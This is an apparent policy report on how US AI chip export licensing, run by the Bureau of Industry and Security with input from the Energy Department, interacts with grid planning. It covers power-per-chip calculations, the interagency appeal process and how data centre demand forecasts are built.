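# Coordinating AI chip export controls with national energy planning

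## How an export decision turns into electricity demand

AI chips are processors built to train or run AI models, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and its main manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips on national security grounds, so a seller often needs government permission to ship them abroad. A chip draws electricity for years wherever it is installed, so a government that decides where chips may go also partly decides which country's grid must power them. Coordinating export controls with energy planning means making decisions about each with knowledge of the other. Separate offices now usually make these decisions, on very different timetables.

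### The export licence

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the list of controlled items and grants or refuses licences. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on both the chip and the buyer. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's (2026) summary of BIS guidance, advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", a list of states under US arms embargoes that includes China. The same rule covers advanced chips sent to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

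The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sets a review policy, which is the starting point for officials assessing a licence application. In January, BIS (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China, each of which still needs a licence.

A think-tank study, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, sets out the procedure's fixed deadlines. BIS has nine calendar days for a first review, after which it may refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second, more senior one. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receipt, not counting delays in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant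 to answer a question.

Actual times vary widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed roughly 30,500 applications in 2025 in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, but that average covers every kind of controlled good. Chips seem to take longer. Licences for chips going to allied countries averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. When CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and the median was 210 days among firms with China as a primary market. Trade associations distributed that survey, and firms with a grievance had more reason to answer it. Even so, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with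 China* (2026) also describes applications pending for one to two years. A company planning a building around a licence date would be unwise to rely on the 90 days.

### What grid planners do

Grid planning starts from a load forecast, an estimate of future electricity demand that planners use to decide what to build. The peak matters most because the system has to meet demand in the highest hour of the year with some margin. For decades planners could apply a growth rate to past consumption. Data centres add demand in increments too large for that method, so the California Energy Commission (2026) forecasts their demand project by project. Seven utilities supply lists of the data centres that have asked for power. Each entry gives the requested megawatts, the expected timeline if there is one, and the status of the request (signed agreement, active application or inquiry).

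Many data centre power requests never turn into buildings, partly because developers file duplicate or speculative ones. Industry insiders estimate that developers drop two-thirds of requests once they have to pay for them (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. An AI data centre is usually a "large load", a single customer big enough to need its own study. The developer first secures land, money and a power contract, and notifies the grid operator. The operator then checks whether the network has enough spare capacity. The two agree on a plan, build their respective parts and test the connection before the site starts up. According to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), operators usually calculate spare capacity by subtracting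 what they have already promised to others from what the lines and substations can safely carry. They then compare the result with the new customer's maximum draw at the annual peak.

Suppose a substation can carry 900 megawatts (MW) and the operator has promised 700. A 300 MW campus fails the test because only 200 MW remains unpromised, even if the substation has 400 MW free in nearly every hour of the year. Song and colleagues cite a US estimate that curtailment of 0.25% would make room for 76 gigawatts (GW), or 76,000 MW, of new load on the existing system.

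Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that a state can have surplus generation but none available at a particular connection point, because line limits, transformers and the electrical strength of the local network restrict how much power reaches it. If the connection point lacks capacity, someone has to build new generation or transmission, and new power plants wait in their own interconnection queue. By the paper's count, about 1,312 GW of proposed generation was waiting in US queues at the end of 2025, slightly more than the roughly 1,250 GW the country already has, but planners cannot count proposals as supply.

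In the United States, BIS decides on export licences after consulting other departments. Utilities forecast load and build local lines, and state commissions decide what utilities may spend and charge. Across much of the country, regional transmission organisations run the high-voltage grid and study new connections under tariffs that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees. In June 2026, FERC ordered all six of the organisations under its jurisdiction to justify or revise their rules for large loads, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). Chipmakers choose which customers to supply first, and data centre companies choose the sites.

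### From chips to megawatts

The electricity that a shipment of chips will need is the number of chips multiplied by the facility power per chip. That second quantity covers the chip itself plus its share of the servers, networking and cooling around it. The research group Epoch AI writes the calculation out in full:

power = chip rating × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

The chip rating is the most power a chip should draw in sustained use. System overhead accounts for the other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

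An H200 has a rating of 700 watts. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, puts its facility power at 1.37 kilowatts, about double. One million H200s therefore need

1,000,000 × 1.37 kW = 1.37 GW,

which is more than a typical nuclear plant produces. Running flat out for a year they would use about 12 terawatt-hours.

Epoch AI's assumptions give a higher answer. It uses a system overhead of 1.82, taken from a server built on the H100, the H200's close predecessor, and estimates a PUE of 1.4 for large AI sites at full load. Multiplying 700 watts by both gives 1.78 kW per chip, or 1.78 GW for the million chips. If the servers need the same power in both calculations, nearly all of the difference comes from cooling and losses, which add about 8% to server power in SemiAnalysis's figure and 40% in Epoch AI's. A planner sizing a connection should lean towards the higher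 number, because the connection has to cope with the hottest, busiest hour.

The GB300 is a newer and hungrier chip, with a rating of 1,400 watts and a facility power of 2.12 kW in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. For 200,000 of them the sum is

200,000 × 2.12 kW = 424 MW.

An actual order of this size allows a check. In October 2025 the British data centre company Nscale (2025) announced a contract to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s. About 104,000 are for a campus of roughly 240 MW in Texas, or 2.3 kW a chip, and about 23,000 are for a 50 MW site in England, or 2.2 kW a chip. At the Texas ratio, the whole order needs about 460 MW. The announcement does not specify whether these power figures include cooling. If they cover only the computing equipment, a PUE of 1.4 would raise the Texas figure to 3.2 kW a chip, close to the 3.4 kW implied by Epoch AI's multipliers for this family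 of chips. A safe range for the order is therefore about 420 to 680 MW. The remaining chips go to Portugal and Norway, so the demand is spread across several separate grids.

These figures describe what the chips would draw if they all ran at full power at once, and actual use is lower. Using the same method, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

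### Two limits on installed computing

A chip without power does nothing, and neither does a powered site without chips. So, to a first approximation, the computing a country can install is the smaller of two numbers:

installed chips = min(chips delivered, powered sites ÷ facility power per chip)

Powered sites are data centre sites with a working electricity supply, and their capacity is measured in megawatts. A country's computing is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or powered sites, so the effect of a chip export on computing at home depends on which of the two is in shorter supply.

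An imaginary country with 2.74 GW of powered sites has enough power for two million H200s at 1.37 kW each. In this example, every exported chip would otherwise have gone to a domestic buyer.

| Case | Chips available | Chips exported | Installed without export | Installed with export | Change in home electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce | 1.6 million | 300,000 | 1.6 million | 1.3 million | −411 MW |
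| Power scarce | 2.5 million | 300,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | none |
| Power scarce, larger export | 2.5 million | 800,000 | 2.0 million | 1.7 million | −411 MW |

When chips are scarce, each exported chip reduces domestic computing. About 548 MW of powered sites were already empty for lack of chips, and the export adds another 411 MW. When power is scarce, the country has 500,000 chips it cannot plug in, so exporting 300,000 of them does not reduce its computing. In the third case, exports exceed the 500,000 spare chips, and each chip beyond that number comes out of domestic capacity. In general, the domestic loss is the number of chips exported minus the number of spare chips, or zero if there are enough spares.

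To tell which row applies, an official needs to know how many chips are available and how many megawatts are ready to use. An export office can ask chipmakers about the chips, but utilities and grid operators have the information about power.

Exports may not displace domestic sales one for one. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Nvidia planned to fill the first Chinese H200 orders from 700,000 chips in stock and to ship another 1.3 million later in 2026. Exporting chips from stock reduces domestic supply only if a domestic buyer wanted them. Making new H200s for export uses factory capacity that could have produced better chips. The think tank Institute for Progress calculates that each exported H200 displaces production of newer B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance, so counting chips understates the loss when the exports are newly made.

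When power is scarce, counting chips leads to the opposite error. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a GB300 does about 63% more computing per kilowatt than an H200 at 8-bit precision, which both chips support. A company short of power will install GB300s first, so H200s are the chips it can most easily do without. Whether chips or power was the tighter constraint in the United States between 2024 and 2026 is disputed, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named power as his company's biggest problem.

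A national total also hides local differences. One company may have chips waiting for a substation in Virginia while another has a powered hall in Texas with no chips to put in it. Unless one sells or leases to the other, power limits the first company while chip supply limits the second. The importing country can also be short of power or chips. If chips go from a country with empty powered sites to one with no spare power, less computing runs worldwide.

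### How long each step takes

Both limits change, but at very different speeds. New generation and transmission, the slowest steps, can take up to ten years, according to the trade publication Energy Central, reporting on a 2026 study by the Electric Power Research Institute. The US is also building few high-voltage lines. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) counts 888 miles of new US lines of 345 kilovolts and above in the previous year. Chip factories are slow to build too. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, though this is a single case, in a country where the company had little experience of building.

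| Step | Time | Source or case |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | 62 days on average; median 210 days for exporters selling mainly to China; one to two years in some cases | Bureau of Industry and Security; CSIS; US-China Business Council |
| Chip order | About two months from stock; six to twelve months for new production | Nvidia's plan for H200s, in SiliconANGLE |
| Data centre, from approval to first running chips | 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in Britain, 42 in Germany | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
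| Data centre, from planning to grid connection | 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia, 10 in Tokyo | Song and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | Two to three years or more | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large transformer | More than two years, up to five | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Connection of a new US power plant | About five years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| New transmission line | Up to ten years | Energy Central |
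| Chip factory | About three and a half years | TSMC's first Arizona factory |

The 24 months for an American data centre and the seven years for Virginia can both be right because they cover different cases. Phillips-Robins and colleagues average over projects that wait for the grid and those that generate their own power on site. They leave out early land permitting, and their American cases come largely from places where building is easy, such as Texas. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in Song and colleagues' comparison and a long queue for grid connections.

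Chips can start shipping within months of a change in export policy. BIS published its new H200 policy in mid-January 2026, and by 14 July, Legis1 reported, an official had confirmed to Congress that the chips were shipping to China. No utility could have built a transmission line in that time. The supply of powered sites is nearly fixed over the period in which a licence takes effect, because it depends on decisions that utilities and regulators made years earlier.

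Planners have the opposite difficulty, because someone who starts a ten-year power line in 2026 has to guess at demand in 2036, after operators have replaced their chips two or three times and export policy has changed an unknown number of times. If the guess is too high, other customers pay for unused equipment, and if it is too low, data centres have to wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs about $550 million for a 100 MW American site. Scaled up to the 424 MW in the GB300 example, that is roughly $2.3 billion, though their model assumes a slightly older chip.

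So far, chips have usually arrived at the end of data centre construction, which limits how much money sits idle when a grid connection is late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer supply contracts could fix delivery dates in advance and leave chips in warehouses. Some data centres are already complete but have no grid connection, according to Song and colleagues.

Planners also find it hard to tell when an export decision has caused a change in expected demand. Suppose a developer with one campus in Ohio and another in the Gulf gets an export licence for the Gulf site, sends its next 100,000 chips there and delays the Ohio campus by a year. The Ohio utility sees only the delay, and customers delay projects for many reasons. The three items California records for each project would not show the cause either, since none of them concerns chips or licences.

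Some measures can get power to new sites faster than building a power line. On-site gas generation typically takes one to two years to procure in the United States and can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner. It costs more than grid power, however, and suits sites of hundreds of megawatts better than the largest ones. Changing connection rules requires no new equipment. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, has introduced a programme that, according to Song and colleagues, lets large customers connect before grid upgrades are complete. Texas takes a similar approach to connecting new power plants, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit it with connection times of two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

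## The Energy Department's seat in US export licensing

The US Department of Energy can already review any export licence application that BIS receives, including those for chips, and it votes on the committees that settle disputes between departments. But it has this role because of its expertise in nuclear weapons, and its reviewers assess whether a foreign buyer could use an item in a weapons programme. They are not required to consider how an export would change domestic electricity demand.

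### A disputed licence, step by step

President Clinton set the procedure in December 1995 in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The regulations in force in 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, keep the same sequence and deadlines.

When a chipmaker applies to send AI chips to a data centre abroad, Commerce refers the application to State, Defense and Energy. Each department has ten days to ask for missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. A department that misses the 30-day deadline, or recommends denial without citing the legal basis, counts as having no objection.

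The case then goes to the Operating Committee, where civil servants from the four departments meet. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair, who considers everyone's recommendations and decides alone. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, compares the role to a neutral judge's. For a few kinds of technology, such as commercial communications satellites, the committee decides by majority vote instead.

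A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are officials of roughly assistant secretary rank. They decide by majority vote, and if they tie, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. The next appeal is to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy also decide by majority vote. The final appeal is to the President. An official confirmed by the Senate can sign the first appeal, but the head of the department has to sign the later ones.

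| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | Commerce | 9 days | 9 |
| Departmental review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, in most cases | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
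| President | The President | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly the 90-day limit, so a department can use every appeal and still reach the President on time. The President has no deadline. The 90 days exclude time officials spend checking the buyer's reliability or seeking assurances from the buyer's government, and a large chip deal could well involve both.

The Energy Department has one of four votes on the advisory committee. The 1995 order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government merged into the State Department in 1999. Overturning an approval takes three votes, because a tie leaves the approval in place. If Commerce supports the export, Energy can stop it in the committee only by winning over both State and Defense.

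Traditionally, about 1% of applications have gone to the Operating Committee, and departments have appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions, according to Kim's account for Bass, Berry & Sims. At those rates, the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would have led to about 300 disputed cases and 15 to 30 appeals. The true figures may be higher, since Kim also describes a jump in disputes after new rules on Huawei and other Chinese companies in 2019 and 2020.

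### What Energy's reviewers look for

The regulations divide licence reviews by type of concern. Defense deals mainly with items controlled for national security and regional stability. The Bureau of Industry and Security says Energy deals primarily with "items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation reasons". The United States controls AI chips mainly for the reasons assigned to Defense, so Energy is unlikely to lead the review of a chip licence. Energy can also notify Commerce that it does not need to see certain types of application, which Commerce then handles without it.

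The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Export Licensing Process for Dual-Use and Munitions Commodities* (1999) is old, but it describes Energy's reviews in the most detail among these sources. At that time, the Nuclear Transfer and Supplier Policy Division, part of the department's nonproliferation office, handled the applications. Commerce sent the data electronically to Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose staff entered it in a classified database. An analyst in the division then chose one of seven laboratories and sites to study the item, and in most cases Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory examined the buyer.

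The analyst weighed the laboratories' findings together with the item's technical significance, the risk of diversion, and the importing country's record on nonproliferation. After a supervisor approved the recommendation, Energy sent Commerce an unclassified version with any conditions. It did not pass on the comments from the laboratories and analysts.

Nonproliferation work has since moved to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within the department, but the purpose of the review seems to have stayed the same. In 2021 Kim wrote for Bass, Berry & Sims that the Energy Department generally focuses on how the importing country could use an item for nuclear weapons activities. That question is relevant to a large cluster of AI chips, because weapons designers rely on computer simulation, but it does not address whether US power infrastructure, such as a substation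 in Ohio, will have customers.

The Energy Department has people who could estimate how much electricity a shipment would have used at a domestic site. Several of the laboratories in the 1999 review network, including Pacific Northwest and Argonne, also do research on the power grid. An analyst could in principle ask them for an estimate, but the review criteria gave no reason to do so.

### The 1999 inspection

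The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked several inspectors general to update a 1993 review of export licensing. In response, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General examined Energy's process and found it mostly adequate. It randomly sampled 60 cases that Commerce had referred to Energy in the first half of 1998 and found that all of them were referred correctly. In a second sample of 60 cases that Commerce had not referred, one should have gone to Energy because the buyer was involved in nuclear work.

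Energy also answered 49 of the 51 sampled cases subject to the 30-day limit on time. The sampled cases took an average of 23 days, although the department's database showed an average of nine days for all of 1998. The inspectors assessed how well the procedure ran and did not examine whether Energy's recommendations were right.

The division's director told the inspectors that Energy objected to very few applications, and that when it recommended denial, its view almost always prevailed. The other departments deferred to Energy on nuclear matters, where nobody doubted its expertise or authority. They might be much less willing to defer if it objected on grounds that none of them recognised as part of export control.

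The inspectors wanted the Energy Department to decide whether the division had enough staff and to settle a dispute over its analysts' access to intelligence. Commerce complained that Energy and other departments did not always send senior enough representatives to the advisory committee, though the inspectors read the order as allowing more junior ones.

The Energy Department can also need export licences itself. If a foreign scientist at one of its laboratories gets access to controlled technology, the law treats that as an export to the scientist's home country. Several staff who hosted foreign scientists did not know or understand this rule, and no office in the department appeared to be in charge of applying it. In response, the department set up a task force on export controls.

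Energy could see what an exporter had applied to ship, but had no access to Commerce's information on whether the goods had left. The inspectors raised this while following up their 1993 recommendations, and advised Energy to seek access. It was one of their smaller findings, but it matters more for electricity than it did for weapons, because forecasting electricity demand requires knowing how many chips went abroad and when. A nonproliferation analyst can do useful work from an application alone, since the main question is whether the buyer is safe.

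### Could Energy object on grid grounds?

Suppose the 50,000 chips in the example are H200s, which would need about 69 MW at 1.37 kW each. Suppose also that the Energy Department's grid specialists know of a finished American site with that much power and no chips, and want the department to oppose the export.

Executive Order 12981 lets the Energy Department review any application and has no list of permitted subjects, so Energy could raise effects on electricity supply. But to object on those grounds, it would have to cite a statute and a regulation, and neither the order nor BIS's review procedures contain a test for such effects. Kim's account for Bass, Berry & Sims suggests how the Operating Committee would respond. Kim writes that when the chair ruled against the Defense Department, it was because the facts did not support the department's recommendation or the case did not meet the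 regulatory requirements for a denial. Officials would tell a department that disliked the result to get the regulation changed. Kim was defending a process she had run, but if Defense could lose on those grounds, an objection based on electricity supply would probably fare worse.

Energy might do better at cabinet level. The Federal Register text directs the Export Administration Review Board, but not the lower committees, to consider "the domestic economy" alongside foreign policy, national security and weapons proliferation. The Energy Secretary, or the head of any other interested agency, can also ask Commerce to send the Board a licence matter that raises a major policy issue, without waiting for an appeal. On such a referral, however, the Board only makes recommendations to the Commerce Secretary. Departments rarely take cases to the Board, and a cabinet secretary is unlikely to do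 so over 69 MW, but might for a deal involving a million chips.

The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, part of the main export control statute, requires the President to rely on the Energy Secretary and other officials, partly to benefit from their experience and capabilities. A lawyer could argue that Energy's experience includes power grids. But the section is mostly about threats to national security and foreign policy, so Energy would have a stronger case arguing that domestic training capacity is itself a security interest and that the export would reduce it. Energy would still need evidence that the empty American site would actually get the chips.

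Congress has written one test of domestic effects into the licensing section that follows. Commerce must assess how an export would affect the US defence industrial base and refuse a licence if the harm would be significant. Applicants must supply the information it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, its 2026 policy on the H200, also sets a condition on domestic supply, but this concerns whether the chips are commercially available in the United States. Chips could meet that condition even if many American buyers were still waiting for a grid connection.

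Domestic shortages used to be a normal subject for these committees. Under the Department of Commerce's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971), the advisory committee had 11 members, including Interior, Agriculture, Transportation and the Atomic Energy Commission, and one of its tasks was to advise on exports of materials in short supply. The Energy Department, which Congress created in 1977, took over the nuclear work begun under the Atomic Energy Commission and some of Interior's electricity functions. By 1995 the advisory committee was much smaller, and the order that re-established it did not mention materials in short supply.

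A president could restore a broader remit without waiting for Congress. The statute's provision that licensing should follow the 1995 order is only a nonbinding "sense of Congress". Three later executive orders have already amended that order, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Another amendment could add grid effects to what the committees consider. Commerce would probably also need a new regulation to refuse licences on those grounds, and the statute would have to support it.

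### Who writes the chip rules

In November 2026 two departments gave conflicting accounts of who controls chip policy. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised Commerce for its delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce was in charge of the matter (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) quoted him as saying that "Commerce has the pen".

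Formally, Commerce cannot block an addition to the Entity List by itself. State, Defense and Energy also sit on the committee that manages the list, and a department that loses a vote can appeal through the same bodies that hear licence disputes. The committee has 30 days to vote, but under the regulations on CustomsMobile, that period starts only when the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal. This may be how several departments could want an addition for months without getting it, though Bessent did not explain where the proposal had stalled. He also did not name Energy among the departments that had wanted to act.

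Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on data centres abroad that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy. Executive Order 12981 gives neither body a vote on licences.

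This is an odd announcement for an agency to make about its own rule. It came straight after Bessent's criticism and may have been meant partly to shift responsibility. If it is accurate, the Treasury and White House staff can write chip export rules outside the committees on which Energy votes. The announcement does not mention Energy, although the department may have commented on a draft.

Commerce still runs the licensing system, though others wrote it. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said publicly that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no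 further limits, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An energy official who wanted the next rule to account for effects on the grid would have had to persuade the Treasury and the National Security Council as well as BIS.

### White House bodies that touch both fields

The Biden White House announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure in September 2024, after a meeting with technology and utility executives. The National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the office of the deputy chief of staff led it. The task force coordinated federal policy to help companies build data centres faster in the United States. National Security Council staff also work on chip controls, so the task force had access to expertise on both data centres and chip controls, but export licences were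 not part of its job. It appears not to have outlasted the Biden administration, and in July 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI infrastructure.

Trump had by then created the National Energy Dominance Council through Executive Order 14213 of February 2025. The Interior Secretary chairs it and the Energy Secretary is vice-chair. The secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce and the Treasury are also members, so every department that votes on export licences is represented. The council advises the President on how to produce more energy, including electricity, and how to speed up permits. The only exports in its mandate are energy exports. In January 2026 it took up data centre power, joining state governors in urging PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants, with technology companies bearing the cost. Its members could also discuss chip exports if the President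 asked them to.

The American AI Exports Program comes closer to linking chip export controls with energy planning. In Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to set up the program to promote packages of American chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications abroad. Commerce must consult State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office when it evaluates proposals from groups of companies. It began implementing the program in October 2025 by requesting public comment.

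The Energy Department can therefore formally comment on a large package of chips before the exporter ships it. The order does not specify what the department should look for, so it could comment on power supply in the United States or the destination country without having to cite a regulation. But Commerce does not have to follow its advice, and companies can export chips without joining the programme. Those that join must still comply with export controls, so any chips that need a licence also go through the BIS procedure.

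## US grid planning and its forecasts of data centre demand

The Energy Department votes on export licences and can also ask federal electricity regulators to consider a new rule, as it did for data centres in October 2025. No American agency can plan the grid by itself, because utilities, state commissions, regional operators and federal regulators each control part of the process. Most of them work from forecasts that start with customers' requests for power, so a change in export policy affects the forecasts only after customers change their plans.

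### Who can order what

| Body | What it decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | How much demand to expect, and which local lines and, in some states, power plants to propose | A state commission must agree before customers pay |
| State commissions | What utilities may spend and charge, and the terms of retail service | Their authority stops at the state border |
| Regional operators, such as PJM | How to run and expand the high-voltage grid, and how to study new connections | FERC must approve their tariffs, the published rates and terms of service |
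| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Whether the rates and terms for interstate transmission are fair | It does not regulate retail service, and has little authority over most of Texas or over municipal and cooperative utilities |
| Energy Department | Whether to put a proposed rule before FERC, and whether to order plants to run in an emergency | FERC makes the final decision on the rule |

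In much of the Southeast, the local utility owns both the power plants and the lines, and the state commission reviews its plans for both. In PJM's region, competing companies own most of the plants, and PJM pays them through auctions to be available when demand peaks. PJM can offer more money for new plants but cannot order anyone to build one.

FERC has two main ways to change an operator's rules. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the operator proposes a change and FERC accepts or rejects it. Under section 206, FERC can itself find an existing tariff unjust or unreasonable and set a replacement.

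The line between state and federal authority is still in dispute. PJM wanted authority to temporarily cut back power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation with them. FERC turned down most of the plan in October, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction and partly because it appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM has to keep the system reliable, but it could not decide alone which data centres would lose power first in a shortage.

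### Forecasts that start with requests

PJM has no queue for large customers. According to PJM (2026), the companies that supply those customers submit adjustments to its long-term forecast, and PJM reviews them every year. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their adjustments for the 2027 forecast. PJM is assessing them under new guidelines that give more weight to how likely each project is to go ahead.

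Forecast demand growth is very large relative to the power systems that must supply it. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the growth. The utility AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier.

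Forecasts can also fall quickly. The energy consultancy E3 (2025) found that Georgia Power's expected large loads dropped by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline. PJM had planned a special "backstop" procurement of 6,800 MW of power for data centres. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

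These swings are bigger than the likely effect of any single export decision. The two million H200s that Nvidia planned to ship to China would need about 2.74 GW, less than half of Georgia Power's revision in one quarter. A planner probably couldn't detect the effect of those exports in a utility's forecast.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) gives several reasons why forecasts tend to be too high. Developers file duplicate requests for power, and utilities that own power plants earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a request. Many of the requests behind the forecasts are not yet under contract, so the developers have little money at stake.

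National forecasts show a similar gap. According to *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, Energy Central's summary of Grid Strategies' work, utilities projected 90 GW of new data centre load by 2030, while independent analysts projected closer to 65 GW. The utilities also assumed that average demand would be 96% of peak demand (a 96% load factor), which Grid Strategies thought unrealistic because even AI data centres need downtime for maintenance.

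### Forecasts that start with chips

The Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates data centre energy use from equipment counts rather than the requests. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's 2024 estimates with newer shipment data and extended them to 2030.

The model starts with figures from the market research firm IDC on manufacturers' past and expected shipments of servers and AI chips. In these figures, AI chip shipments rise from just over seven million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. The model then assigns the chips to servers of different sizes. For example, it counts a rack of 72 Nvidia chips as 18 servers with four chips each. To calculate how many of these servers are running in any year, it assumes that each stays in use for five years.

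The next step is to estimate how much power a server draws on average:

average power = (working power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Utilisation is a server's average workload over the year as a share of its maximum. A server that draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle averages 3.2 kW at 20% utilisation. The model multiplies this average by the number of servers and the hours in a year to get their electricity use, then adds storage, networking and cooling.

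| Case | Data centre electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Difference from reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 | – |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips installed | 664 | +2.4% |
| Chips last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Answering users' queries takes more power | 782 | +20.6% |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | −19.6% |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | +29.9% |

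In the reference case, data centres would use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024. Grid planners need demand in gigawatts more than annual use in terawatt-hours, and the conversion is rough. The 2030 figure is an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half of the connection capacity their operators request, because operators want spare capacity for maintenance and failures. On that assumption, the connections would total 148 GW.

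The case that changes electricity use the most assumes that chips answering users' queries are used more heavily and draw more power when idle. It doesn't change the grid connections that sites need, because the equipment is the same and so is each site's maximum power demand. The assumption is also hard to check, because there are few measurements of how heavily these chips are used. The laboratory earlier estimated 40% utilisation for this work, but industry experts said that was much too high, so it now uses a figure that reaches 20% by 2030.

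The shipment data have problems too. IDC has information on orders only six months to two years ahead, and it has cut its forecasts for chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, though its revenue forecasts rose during part of that period. Manufacturers are selling fewer, larger and more expensive chips, so lower shipments do not necessarily mean lower electricity demand. IDC accounts for this by treating future high-end chips as equivalents of one current model, Nvidia's B300.

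The other weakness is more relevant to exports. For custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use, IDC has only a worldwide total, and the reference case assumes that all of them go to the United States. This assumption certainly overstates the US total, since Google sells computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues found no data on how many to subtract. BIS might have some of this data, but only for shipments that needed a licence, and American companies can install many chips abroad without one.

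### Whether the world can make enough chips

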